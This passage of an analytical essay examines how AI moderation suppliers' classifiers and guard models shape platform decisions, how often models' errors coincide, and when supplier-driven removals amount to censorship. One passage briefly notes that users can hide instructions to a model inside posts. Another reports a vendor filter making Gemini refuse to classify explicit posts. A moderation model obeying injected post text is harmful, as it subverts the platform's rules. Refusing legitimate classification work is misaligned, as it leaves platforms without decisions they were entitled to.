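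A supplier's definitions can also enter a platform's decisions through the policy itself. Bluesky doesn't publish the detailed instructions that its moderators follow, so the researchers based the notes for the automated labels on Hive's documentation and had Claude Sonnet turn the notes into policy points. A platform that borrowed its policy wording from a vendor would adopt the vendor's distinctions, no matter how faithfully its new model followed the policy.

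### Guard models and other people's rules

The guard models did worst, although their makers had trained them for safety work. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.14 using its own list of harms, compared with 0.44 for Llama 4 Scout, the general model it derives from. Giving it Bluesky's policy raised its score only to 0.24, and it still often classed nudity and rude insults as safe even when the policy described them. The policy did reduce the share of posts from verified organisations that it wrongly flagged, from 15% to 4%. None of those posts needed a label.

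Llama Guard 4 is a much smaller model than Llama 4 Scout, which may explain part of the gap. But a few pages of instructions also did not undo Meta's training, which fits Zentropi's finding that Llama Guard 4 was bad at following a customer's own criteria.

A model that accepts any policy can still apply it poorly. Shieldstral, a recent guard model, is designed to work with whatever rules the customer supplies, yet it flagged 34% of the random posts. Majumdar and colleagues asked it ten questions about each post, one for each label, and flagged the post if any answer scored above 0.5. This gave the model ten chances to flag each post wrongly, so a higher threshold might have reduced wrong flags considerably.

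### When the policy and the model's default conflict

The cases that matter most for the carry-over argument are those where the platform's rule conflicts with the model's default, and a better average score doesn't show what happens in them. Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), three researchers at eBay, looked for these cases directly in *Alignment Inertia*. They first asked two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to decide without any criteria whether to remove or allow posts. They then supplied a policy that was either more permissive or more restrictive than the model's default, and counted how many decisions changed.

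They call the result the override success rate:

override success rate = decisions that changed ÷ decisions in conflict with the new policy

For hate speech, the permissive policy changed 50.9% of Llama's decisions that conflicted with it and 73.4% of Mistral's. The restrictive policy changed 48.0% of Llama's and 58.1% of Mistral's. The lowest figure was for medical misinformation, where a restrictive policy changed 10.2% of Llama's decisions to allow a claim. Taken at face value, these results mean that a model often sticks to the judgement it learned in training when a platform's written rule conflicts with it.

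However, the method overstates the resistance because it treats every post that the model removed by default as a conflict with the permissive policy, including posts that the policy also forbids. Llama removed 373 of the 500 hate-speech test posts by default and still removed 183 of them under the permissive policy. But 150 of the 500 posts came from the dataset's hate-speech class, and the permissive policy still banned explicit dehumanisation of protected groups. Many of the 183 supposed failures could therefore be correct decisions, and in principle so could all of the about 110 removals that Mistral kept.

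The same problem affects the study's most surprising claim, that fine-tuning often made models harder to override. After fine-tuning on the restrictive hate-speech policy, Llama's success rate fell from 48.0% to 21.3%. But the fine-tuned model's rate was 75.0% for hate speech and 79.2% for offensive posts, and was low, at 5.1%, only for posts the dataset classed as neither. A policy against slurs and offensive language gives no reason to remove those posts, so the model was probably right to leave them up. On this reading, fine-tuning taught Llama the new policy fairly well, which supports Wisniak's view that a platform can escape a model's defaults by retraining it thoroughly.

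Some resistance probably remains, particularly in the medical results, but the published figures cannot show how much. A platform could measure this by collecting posts on which its moderators disagree with the model's default verdict, then checking how many verdicts change when the model is given the platform's policy.

### Where the policy gives no clear answer

No policy settles every case in advance, and the model's own tendencies matter more where the text is open to interpretation. With the full Bluesky policy, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 usually chose the same label. Their agreement on the posts that Bluesky had labelled was 0.78 on Gwet's AC1, a measure that allows for agreement by chance and equals 1 when two judges always agree. It was higher on the other three sets. Detailed rules increased agreement between most pairs of models, so some of it came from the shared policy and not only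 from similar training. (High agreement doesn't by itself mean that models make the same mistakes, which is a separate question.)

In the remaining disagreements, Gemma tended to label crude political insults as rude, while Qwen more often allowed them as legitimate debate. One post said that punching Nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie. Gemma classified it as a threat and Qwen as a political opinion, and both quoted Bluesky's policy in support. Two of the researchers judged which model had decided better in such cases, and they often disagreed. Replacing Gemma with Qwen would therefore change what a platform allows in heated political argument even if its written rules stayed the same, and it would be hard to say that either model had broken them.

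Majumdar and colleagues also asked the models to quote the rules behind their verdicts on the posts that Bluesky had labelled. Gemma left 50% of the 177 rules unquoted and Qwen left 48%. Some of these rules, such as those on copyright, had little to do with the posts. A model asked for reasons after its verdict may also give a justification that played no part in the decision. The counts are therefore weak evidence that models ignore half of a policy, but they are a reason for a platform to test whether its less common rules have any effect.

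### Reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are a harder case, because the same word can be an insult from an outsider and a sign of affection or pride within the group. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested general models and moderation systems on 300 posts containing an anti-Black slur, an anti-gay slur or a slur against women. For each post, at least five members of the relevant community had judged whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory.

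Agreement between the systems and the communities' majority view was poor, with an overall Cohen's kappa between −0.10 and 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The systems did best on the slur against women and worst on the anti-Black slur, for which only one model scored above zero, at 0.04. WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. The institute built it to check requests to chatbots, which partly explains the result, but platforms that reuse such tools for posts will get the same results.

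A model can depart from its maker's own written policy, and platforms that use the model inherit the mistake. Llama Guard 3's definition of hate covers content that demeans or dehumanises people for characteristics such as race. Friendly use of a slur within the group it targets does neither, yet the model flagged reclaimed uses of the anti-Black and anti-gay slurs at high rates.

Chance and Chang then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. Gemma 2 and GPT-4o improved, while Llama 3 and WildChat, another general model, got worse. The definitions could not affect Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard, because neither took custom instructions in this test. Google's ShieldGemma, a guard model that reads its policy from the prompt, improved most. Its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64 after the researchers added a statement that reclaimed language was not a violation. Chance and Chang attribute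 this to the model giving lower scores to every kind of post, without getting better at telling the uses apart. However, scores fell further for reclaimed uses than for derogatory ones, by an average of 0.13 against 0.06, so the instruction may have helped the model distinguish them somewhat. It also made the model more likely to miss real abuse.

The audit also reports results from steering OpenAI's moderation endpoint with a prompt. These results are hard to interpret because the endpoint, as OpenAI describes it, returns flags and scores and does not accept a custom policy.

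The comparison without definitions somewhat disadvantaged the models, because the community members had to assume that the author belonged to the group, but only the prompt with definitions gave the models that assumption. This points to a limit on what better rules can do. If a word's meaning depends on who wrote it, the model needs information about the author or the community that a policy does not contain. A platform could supply some of it, for instance by stating in the prompt that a post comes from a forum for gay men. Otherwise the model has to rely on what it learned about the word in training.

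### Instructions that outrank the platform's

A developer's instructions may override even a clear moderation policy. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, point out that a language model often works under several layers of instructions. Developers train their models to put the developer's instructions first, then those of the business using the model, then those of the end user. A platform's moderation policy is in the second layer, so if it conflicts with an instruction from the developer, the model is meant to follow the developer's instruction, which the platform may not be able to see.

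This argument is about how the systems work, and the paper doesn't measure how often such conflicts affect moderation. Majumdar and colleagues did find something similar. When Gemini was given the written policy, it refused to classify up to 0.7% of the posts that Bluesky had labelled. When the researchers supplied past posts as examples, some of them explicit, refusals reached 11.4%. Google's filter blocked those requests before the model produced any answer, so rewording the policy could not have changed the outcome. Such refusals only delay a decision if the platform sends unanswered posts to a human reviewer, but if its software treats a missing answer as a violation, it will remove every post that the supplier's system refuses to classify.

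Running an open-weight model avoids this problem, because the platform's prompt is then the only source of instructions apart from what the model learned in training. The open-weight models in the Bluesky test refused no requests.

Neumann and colleagues describe further limits of policy-as-prompt. A user can hide instructions to the model inside a post. Small changes in wording can alter verdicts, so a platform has to test each new version of its policy before relying on it. The model may also influence the rules. If it keeps misapplying a rule, the easiest fix is to rewrite the rule in terms the model handles better. Volunteer moderators who do this repeatedly could end up with community guidelines that reflect what the model can apply, and they would get less practice at judging cases themselves. Nobody has yet shown how common this is, but it would be hard to detect because the written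 rules and the model's verdicts would match.

### Which tools pass on the most

How much of a maker's judgement reaches users depends heavily on the kind of tool.

| Tool | What the platform can change | What stays with the maker |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation endpoint with fixed categories | Thresholds, choice of categories, what happens to flagged posts | Definitions, the ranking of posts, the timing of updates |
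| Guard model trained on a fixed list of harms | How to act on its verdicts; in some cases the policy text, with limited effect | Most of what the model learned to treat as harmful |
| General model on the supplier's servers | The written policy, its exceptions and examples | Unclear cases, refusals, higher-ranking instructions |
| General open-weight model | The written policy and, through fine-tuning, the model itself | Defaults on anything the policy and training examples leave out |

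Moderation endpoints and fixed guard models pass on the most of their makers' judgements, and small services have the strongest reasons to choose them because they are cheap and need little setup. The argument that a maker's judgements carry over is therefore most convincing for a small forum that installs such a tool and keeps its defaults. It is weaker for a platform that gives a capable general model a detailed policy and tests the results, although the platform still inherits the way the model classifies borderline posts. It is weakest for a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own moderators' decisions, which it can do only if it can afford the work and the licence allows it.

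## Whether shared classifiers shut out the same speech everywhere

When a platform wrongly removes a post, the author can often publish it somewhere else. That helps less if the other platform uses the same classifier, or one that makes the same mistakes. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses "monoculture" to describe many decision-makers relying on one algorithm. The word comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop if every field contains the same variety. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extends the term to systems that are only similar, for example because they share training data.

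Bommasani and colleagues call the harm that might follow "outcome homogenization", in which the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker they deal with. One example is a job applicant whom every employer's screening software rejects. The equivalent in moderation is a permitted post that every platform takes down.

### Counting the posts that fail everywhere

A few posts will fail everywhere through bad luck, even if the platforms' classifiers have nothing in common. Bommasani and colleagues therefore compare the observed rate of failing everywhere with the rate that independent errors would produce:

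homogenization = share of posts that every platform wrongly removes ÷ (platform 1's error rate × platform 2's error rate × …)

A result of 1 means the errors overlap as much as chance would predict, and a higher result means they fall on the same posts more often than that.

Suppose users submit the same million permitted posts to three platforms, and each platform wrongly removes 5% of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three remove a given post is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125%, which comes to 125 posts. If the platforms share a classifier and a threshold, they all remove the same 5%, or 50,000 posts, which is 400 times as many.

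Real platforms probably fall between these extremes. If the three follow one shared verdict for a random half of the posts and reach separate verdicts on the rest, the share that all three remove is half of 5% plus half of 0.0125%, or about 2.5%.

| Errors | Posts that at least one platform removes | Posts that all three remove | Total wrong removals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 142,625 | 125 | 150,000 | 1 |
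| Half shared | about 96,300 | about 25,100 | 150,000 | about 200 |
| Fully shared | 50,000 | 50,000 | 150,000 | 400 |

The expected number of wrong removals is the same in all three cases. Sharing a classifier concentrates those removals on fewer posts, so 50,000 posts lose every outlet, but about 93,000 that would have lost at least one platform now lose none. This is a worse outcome only if losing all three platforms is more than three times as bad as losing one. That is probably true for a witness trying to publish evidence of a crime, since one remaining outlet may be enough, but probably not for a joke.

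The ratio is a poor guide to how many people are harmed. If the shared classifier wrongly removed only 1% of permitted posts, the ratio would rise to 10,000, even though the number of posts shut out everywhere would fall from 50,000 to 10,000. Bommasani and colleagues chose a relative measure so that good average accuracy would not hide the people whom every system fails, but judging the damage also requires the number of posts shut out.

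In their own experiments, sharing training data reliably increased homogenization on three datasets common in fairness research, while sharing a foundation model had mixed effects. Systems failed more uniformly when developers left the shared model unchanged and trained only a simple layer on top than when they fine-tuned the model. The models tested are now old, but the result suggests that two platforms will share fewer errors if each fine-tunes the same model on its own moderators' decisions than if both use it unchanged.

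### When an arbitrary decision becomes a wrong

A classifier can reject a post because of an accidental pattern in its training data. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that such a decision, taken alone, does not wrong the person it affects. They focus on hiring and lending, and call a decision arbitrary if it comes from a method that serves the decision-maker's aims badly. A bank that turns away good borrowers because of poor software loses money, but it has no duty to the borrowers to pursue profits efficiently.

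Creel and Hellman argue that the case is different when many banks use the same software, or software trained on the same data. A rejected borrower then cannot get a loan anywhere. A loss that large needs a justification, and an arbitrary method cannot provide one. In their view, the wrong is therefore the systematic exclusion, and even an accurate tool could cause it if the harm outweighed the tool's usefulness to the banks. They add that how serious the wrong is depends on how many decision-makers share the tool and how important the lost opportunity is.

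Unlike lenders, platforms publish their rules. Creel and Hellman accept that an employer who announces its criteria and then ignores them may wrong an applicant by breaking a promise. On that reasoning, a single mistaken removal can wrong a user, whatever happens on other platforms. Sharing a classifier makes this wrong more serious, particularly for someone whose ordinary way of writing repeatedly triggers the classifier.

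Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, tested how much a toxicity classifier's output depends on chance. They trained one classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that affects the starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as the published one. For 34% of the test texts, the 35 versions did not all produce the same label. For a second classifier, with 16 versions, the figure was 24%. Labels differed more often for anti-LGBTQ texts than for sexist ones, and they sometimes differed even when all the human labellers had agreed.

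Gomez and colleagues overstate this result when they compare it to a judge who flips a coin in a third of all cases. The 34% includes texts that only one of the 35 versions classified differently from the rest. Two versions chosen at random differed on only 8.3% of texts, and when the versions were split, about five on average differed from the other 30. The texts were also unusually hard to classify. Some came from collections designed to defeat classifiers, and on one of these the published version was right only 58% of the time.

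The low rate of disagreement also implies that retraining a classifier on the same data leaves most of its errors in place, though it changes some verdicts at random. On Social Bias Frames, a collection of largely indirect insults, the published classifier was wrong on about 36% of texts, and two versions disagreed on 8.7%. When two yes-or-no classifiers disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. If the retrained versions were as accurate there as the published one, any two would therefore both be wrong on about 32% of the texts, compared with 13% if their errors were independent.

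Prompts are another source of variation. Changes to a prompt can alter a language model's verdicts, as *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) also found, so two platforms that use the same model with different prompts will not remove exactly the same posts.

Creel and Hellman would use such differences to reduce systematic exclusion. They propose keeping several classifiers of similar quality and choosing one at random for each decision, so that no single flaw always excludes the same person. Gomez and colleagues object to the randomness because, under human rights law, a restriction on speech should follow from a rule. For a single platform, they have the better argument. A platform that chose its classifier at random could not explain to a user why it had removed only one of two identical posts, and a persistent abuser could keep posting until a lenient classifier came up. Differences between platforms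 spread the errors without either problem, provided that each platform applies its own rules consistently.

### Why theories of hiring fit moderation badly

Most of the theory of monoculture concerns employers, who compete for the same people. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's own ranking. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas its own ranking would have added an independent judgement. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in one is better on average than the runner-up in the other.

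A hiring algorithm that is only somewhat more accurate than the firms' own judgement can still be the better option for each firm, whatever the other does. But a firm that chooses more accurately also leaves weaker candidates for its competitor. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under conditions that common models of ranking satisfy, both firms can rationally adopt the same algorithm and make worse hires on average than if both had relied on their own judgement, even when the algorithm works as intended.

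This result depends on rivalry. Once one firm has hired a candidate, the other cannot, but several platforms can publish the same post. Suppose the three platforms in the earlier example replace their separate classifiers, which wrongly remove 5% of permitted posts, with a shared one that removes 4%. Moderation improves on average, with total wrong removals falling from 150,000 to 120,000, but the number of permitted posts removed from all three platforms rises from 125 to 40,000.

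*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) disputes that monoculture shuts out more people. If 90 firms each hire one person from a pool of 100, ten people end up without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm, though sharing one can change which ten. When firms share a ranking, a candidate whom the first firm passes over may be next on the list and get the second job.

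They also reject the idea that a shared algorithm must be more dangerous for a disadvantaged group. With a single algorithm, all the members of a group miss out only if that algorithm puts them at the bottom. With 90 algorithms, people can miss out without being at the bottom of all 90, because a person whom every algorithm ranks second can end up jobless if each firm has a different first choice.

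Hedden and Raghavan concede that their argument fails if every firm hires everyone who scores above a fixed threshold, because diverse algorithms would then get more people hired. They set this case aside because it assumes that diversity creates jobs. That is a fair objection in a labour market, but it doesn't apply to moderation, where a platform compares each post with a threshold and has no set number of posts to allow. In the three-platform example, 999,875 of the million posts are allowed on at least one platform if errors are independent, compared with 950,000 if the platforms share a classifier.

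Their point about groups does not hold in content moderation, for the same reason. Posts don't compete for places, so a post disappears everywhere only if it scores above the threshold on every platform. Three independently built classifiers are less likely to all misjudge a dialect than a single shared classifier is to misjudge it.

Their reply still applies where space is limited. A recommendation feed has only so many places near the top, so when shared software pushes one post down, another moves up. Demotion therefore does not change how many posts reach the top, and the worry is mainly about which posts are repeatedly pushed down.

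### Abuse, audits and audiences

Diverse classifiers also make it easier for harmful posts to stay up somewhere. Suppose three platforms each catch 80% of the posts that their rules forbid. The share of forbidden posts that get through on at least one platform is 20% if the platforms use the same classifier, but 48.8% if their errors are independent. A video of a killing may do its damage even if only one platform misses it, which is why companies share hash lists for such material. A personal insult does most of its harm where the target and the target's friends will read it, so it matters less if an unrelated site misses it.

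Sharing a classifier can also help abusers. If the platforms' errors were independent, only 0.8% of the forbidden posts would get past all three, but a shared classifier would let 20% past all of them. Someone who discovers a spelling that the classifier misses can use it everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan describe a similar problem in hiring, where a single test gives applicants one target to game. But they point out that applicants facing many tests can pick one and game that. Similarly, an abuser who needs only one outlet could target a single platform's classifier.

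Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination is easier to trace to its source when all outcomes depend on a single algorithm. One audit of a popular classifier would cover every platform that uses it, and one correction could help them all. But auditors need access to the version that platforms use, which researchers studying Hive did not have, and the supplier has to be willing to act on what the auditors find. Platforms also lose a useful warning if they all make the same error, because none of them sees competitors allowing the posts it takes down and so has that reason to check its classifier.

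The homogenization ratio also ignores audience size, because it counts every platform equally. A campaign group that loses its page on a network with millions of users gains little from being allowed to post on a forum with 300. This weakens the argument that diversity among small services protects speech. The largest networks build their own classifiers, so the more realistic danger is that a post disappears from many small services at once. That matters most to people who rely on those services because the large networks have banned them or offer no community for them.

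### Whether different companies' models make the same mistakes

Platforms that buy from different suppliers will still make the same errors if the suppliers' models fail on the same posts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. On a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a figure of 87% for legal questions.

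These percentages do not apply directly to moderation. A classifier that chooses between "remove" and "allow" can give only one wrong answer, so two classifiers that are both wrong about a post always agree. The relevant measure for moderation is how often both are wrong about the same post.

In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if each firm had ranked them independently at random. Part of that gap is legitimate, because weak applicants should do badly with every firm.

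Several studies from 2026 measure overlapping errors more directly, usually among language models that act as judges or labellers. A common summary is the number of independent judges that a panel is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping data, used 21 combinations of model and prompt whose errors had an average correlation of 0.36. They were equivalent to 21 ÷ 8.2, or about 2.6, independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that its nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten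 open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, the style of prompt or the training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

Changing supplier helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between families. The half-shared case in the three-platform example corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. If errors overlapped in the same way at *SynthAVE*'s levels, three platforms using one family would jointly remove about 27,000 of the million permitted posts, and three using different families would remove about 17,000. That is roughly a third fewer, but still far more than the 125 that independent errors would produce. These correlations come from shopping data, and those for hate speech may differ.

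In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better predictor of shared errors than the supplier's name. They used a compression program to estimate how much structure two models' writing had in common, then compared the models' wrong answers on ten benchmarks. Their measure of shared failure, in which 0 is the level expected by chance, fell from 0.167 for the pairs whose writing was most alike to 0.086 for the pairs whose writing differed most. Even the least similar models failed together more often than expected by chance.

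A high correlation between models' errors can also come from how researchers define an error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, so an event that surprises everyone pushes all three errors in the same direction, even if the models reached their forecasts independently. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the models share a particular bias.

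Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise a more general objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Two models may fail together simply because some questions are hard, as two unrelated students might on the same exam. When the researchers accounted for question difficulty in the kind of data that Kim and colleagues had used, much of the excess correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

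However, Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, this method treats the affected questions as hard and finds no monoculture. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models did not appear correlated, but a correlation emerged as they added models from other companies. They could not determine whether the original finding reflected hard questions or a monoculture so complete that their method missed it.

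When a post disappears everywhere, the right remedy depends on the cause, even though the cause makes no difference to the user. If all the classifiers misclassify a post because its meaning depends on context, changing supplier will not help, but a human reviewer who knows the context might. If they misclassify it because their makers used the same training data, a supplier with different data could help.

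### Tests on hate speech and political speech

All these studies use tasks with known answers, but the right decision about a post depends partly on the platform's rules. The few tests on moderation and similar material have had mixed results.

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) ran four language models on HateCheck, a set of test sentences for hate-speech classifiers. All four were wrong on the same 26 sentences, 9.5 times the 2.7 expected if their errors were independent within each type of sentence. Calculating the expected number by type partly accounts for some sentences being harder than others.

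However, 24 of the 26 were general abuse, such as "You are human garbage." All four models labelled these sentences hate speech, but HateCheck does not, because they do not attack a protected group. A platform that forbids hatred but permits rudeness would wrongly remove such posts whichever of the four models it used, unless its instructions corrected the model, though a platform that also bans personal abuse would want them removed. Much of the overlap therefore arises because the models share a broader definition of hate than the benchmark's.

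Models' errors also overlapped substantially on political speech. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) used language models to classify statements as expressing solidarity with migrants or opposition to it. Of the statements that at least one of two models misclassified, 57% to 64% were misclassified by both. Independent errors would overlap that much only if each model were wrong about three quarters of the time. When both models were wrong, though, they chose the same wrong label in just under half of cases.

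Commercial moderation services share some faults but not others. *Watching the Watchers* (2024), an audit of cloud-based moderation tools, found that all of them struggled with indirect hate speech and showed bias concerning LGBTQ+ people. Other problems were specific to one supplier. Microsoft's tool, for instance, missed a great deal of hate speech. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (2026) found that companies that advise advertisers on which pages to avoid often rated the same news articles differently, so a publisher that one company marks as unsafe may still be acceptable to another.

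Models can also raise largely different false alarms. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), five models searched computer logs for signs of intrusion. Of the harmless items wrongly flagged, 350 were each flagged by only one or two models. With one way of presenting the data, only 19 were flagged by four or more. Searching logs differs from judging posts, but the result is a reason not to assume that the high correlations among judges apply to every task.

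Differences in strictness between classifiers also limit how much speech is removed everywhere. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) used four open-weight models to score the same 240,647 texts for hate. At a threshold of 0.5, Llama 3.1 flagged 0.19% of them, Mistral 2.05%, Qwen 2.38% and Gemma 6.03%. If four platforms each used a different one of these models at that threshold, the platform using Gemma would remove about 14,500 texts, but at most about 460 would be removed from all four, because Llama flagged no more than that.

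When platforms share one classifier but set different thresholds, only the posts that the most lenient platform removes disappear everywhere. Different thresholds protect less speech if platforms adjust them until they all remove a similar share of posts, and they offer no protection if every platform keeps the supplier's recommended setting. Nobody has yet published a homogenization ratio for real platforms. Calculating one would require the platforms' decisions on the same set of posts and a separate judgement of which removals were wrong under each platform's rules.

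## When a supplier's classification amounts to censorship

People use "censorship" for anything from a government closing a newspaper to a forum deleting swear words. The law treats these very differently, even though the author may lose the same post either way. Whether a classifier's supplier takes part in censorship therefore depends on who wanted the speech removed and what power they used.

A state restricts speech when a public authority uses its power to prevent or punish it. Some restrictions are justified, such as bans on death threats, and lawyers usually keep the term "state censorship" for those that are not. A platform enforcing its own rules has less power than a state. A knitting forum that deletes political posts limits what people can say there, but it cannot fine them or keep them off other sites. Wisniak accepts that platforms may set stricter rules than international human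 rights norms, as long as they enforce those rules proportionately and without discrimination.

States can also influence moderation without ordering the removal of particular posts. If a law fines platforms for hosting illegal posts, a cautious platform will delete lawful ones too, which lawyers call collateral censorship. Suppose the fine is $50,000 and deleting a post costs the platform $1 in lost goodwill. The platform then saves money on average by deleting any post with more than a 1 in 50,000 chance of being illegal.

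Jawboning is informal government pressure on a private company to restrict speech. It can take the form of a phone call, a letter or a public scolding, and it ranges from persuasion, which officials are entitled to attempt, to threats.

### The Article 19 test

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds the states that have joined it, protects the right to seek, receive and impart ideas of all kinds. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) is the authoritative reading of that right. Under it, a state may restrict expression only if the restriction passes all three parts of a test:

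1. A law must provide for it. The law has to be public and precise enough for people to know how to behave, and it must not give unlimited discretion to whoever enforces it.
2. It must serve one of the aims that the treaty lists: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
3. It must be necessary for that aim and proportionate to it.

The state has to show the legal basis for what it does. It may never use these grounds to silence people who argue for multi-party democracy or human rights.

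Classifiers are hard to reconcile with the requirement that a law be public and precise. If a statute required suppliers to flag every post scoring above 0.6 for extremism, the threshold would be public, but people could not use it to work out which sentences were safe to post, because the score depends on patterns the classifier learned in training and can change at the next update. Wisniak makes the related point that automated moderation in general often lacks the transparency needed to show that a restriction passes the test.

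The treaty binds states, not companies, although the United Nations also asks businesses to respect human rights. But the UN Human Rights Committee says states must protect people from private acts that impair free expression, to the extent that the right can apply between private parties. A government might therefore be failing in its own duty if it did nothing while one supplier's classifier silenced a minority on most of the country's forums, even if no official had asked for it. It is unclear how much the government would have to do.

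### American law on government pressure

In the United States, the First Amendment restrains the government but leaves private companies largely free to decide what they carry. Officials may be tempted to press a company to do what they cannot do themselves.

The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Middle Tennessee State University's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* recounts how a Rhode Island commission pressed book distributors not to carry titles it found objectionable. The commission had no power to punish anyone, but the distributors had good reason to take its messages as threats, so the Supreme Court held that their compliance was not voluntary.

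The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same principle to insurance. Maria Vullo ran the New York department that regulates insurers. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that, after a school shooting in 2018, she told Lloyd's of London that her department would lose interest in its unrelated breaches of insurance law if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Court ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. The test is whether an official's conduct "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action" in order to punish or suppress speech. Courts look at the official's authority, what the official said and how the company reacted. An offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat, and the fact that some of the NRA's insurance was illegal did not excuse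 the alleged coercion.

The ruling concerned insurers, which do not publish anything, so it is not limited to companies that carry speech. It would also cover an official who threatened a classifier's supplier. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, had urged the Court to focus on the official's coercion rather than on whether the company's own conduct counted as state action. Under that approach, a user's complaint is against the official, and the supplier is more like another victim.

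Such a complaint can be hard to prove. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users sued dozens of federal officials who had urged platforms to act against false claims about COVID-19 and elections. The Court held, six to three, that none of the plaintiffs had standing, meaning a personal stake that an injunction could protect. They had to show a substantial risk that a particular official's pressure would soon lead a particular platform to restrict one of them. But the platforms had their own reasons to moderate, and had begun restricting some of the plaintiffs' posts before most of the disputed contacts. The Court did not decide whether the officials had coerced anyone.

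Pressure on a supplier would be even harder to prove. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* had to connect an official to a platform and the platform to a post. Someone whose post was removed because of a classifier would also have to show that the official influenced the supplier and that the supplier's change to the classifier led to the platform's decision, usually without knowing which classifier the platform used.

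### One change, four explanations

Suppose 50 forums automatically remove any post that a supplier's classifier marks as extremist. The supplier lowers the classifier's threshold from 0.8 to 0.6, and the forums remove more posts. Users see the same result whatever the supplier's reason for the change, but the legal position depends on that reason.

| Why the threshold fell | Under Article 19 | Under American case law |
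|---|---|---|
| The supplier decided alone | No state restriction, though the state may have a duty to protect users | No claim against the government |
| A minister telephoned | Fails for lack of a public law, if pressure caused the change | Unlawful if the call conveyed a threat, but hard for a user to prove |
| A law required it | Depends on the law's precision, aim and proportionality | Courts review the law itself |
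| The supplier switched to a model trained under another country's censorship law | That country's law may fail the test, but it does not bind the forums | No claim unless American officials were involved |

A supplier's classification is not state censorship when the supplier acts alone, though it may still be bad for free expression. The supplier may have misjudged the threshold or be reacting to complaints from advertisers. A forum can set its own threshold if it receives scores and not only a yes-or-no mark.

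The telephone call is the hardest case. If the minister said that a video was spreading and asked the supplier to check whether its classifier recognised it, that is persuasion. If the minister also mentioned the supplier's pending licence, it is probably coercion. A change soon after the call does little on its own to show that the call caused it, because the supplier might have planned the change already, as some of the platforms in *Murthy* had.

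A law that orders the change is easier to examine because it is public. It may also be easier to justify, for instance if it targets instructions for making bombs. But a lower threshold also flags more permitted posts. In the earlier example of a million posts, moving from the middle threshold to the lower one caught 3,000 more violations and flagged 39,200 more permitted posts, or about 13 for each additional violation caught. If the forums remove flagged posts automatically, a government would struggle to call that proportionate unless the violations were very serious.

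In the case of the imported model, no official has contacted anyone in the forums' country. The foreign state has censored speech within its own borders, and the forums have bought a model that may reflect some of that censorship. If the foreign state neither intended nor knew of the sale, it seems wrong to say that it is censoring the forums' users. The forums are responsible for testing what they buy, and if they fail to, their own government may have a duty to protect users.

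### Whether concentration makes censorship cheaper

Critics of concentration can argue from these cases that a concentrated market for classifiers makes censorship easier. States can press private companies to restrict speech, and pressing a few companies takes less effort than pressing many. A change at a supplier also reaches all its customers, who may never notice it.

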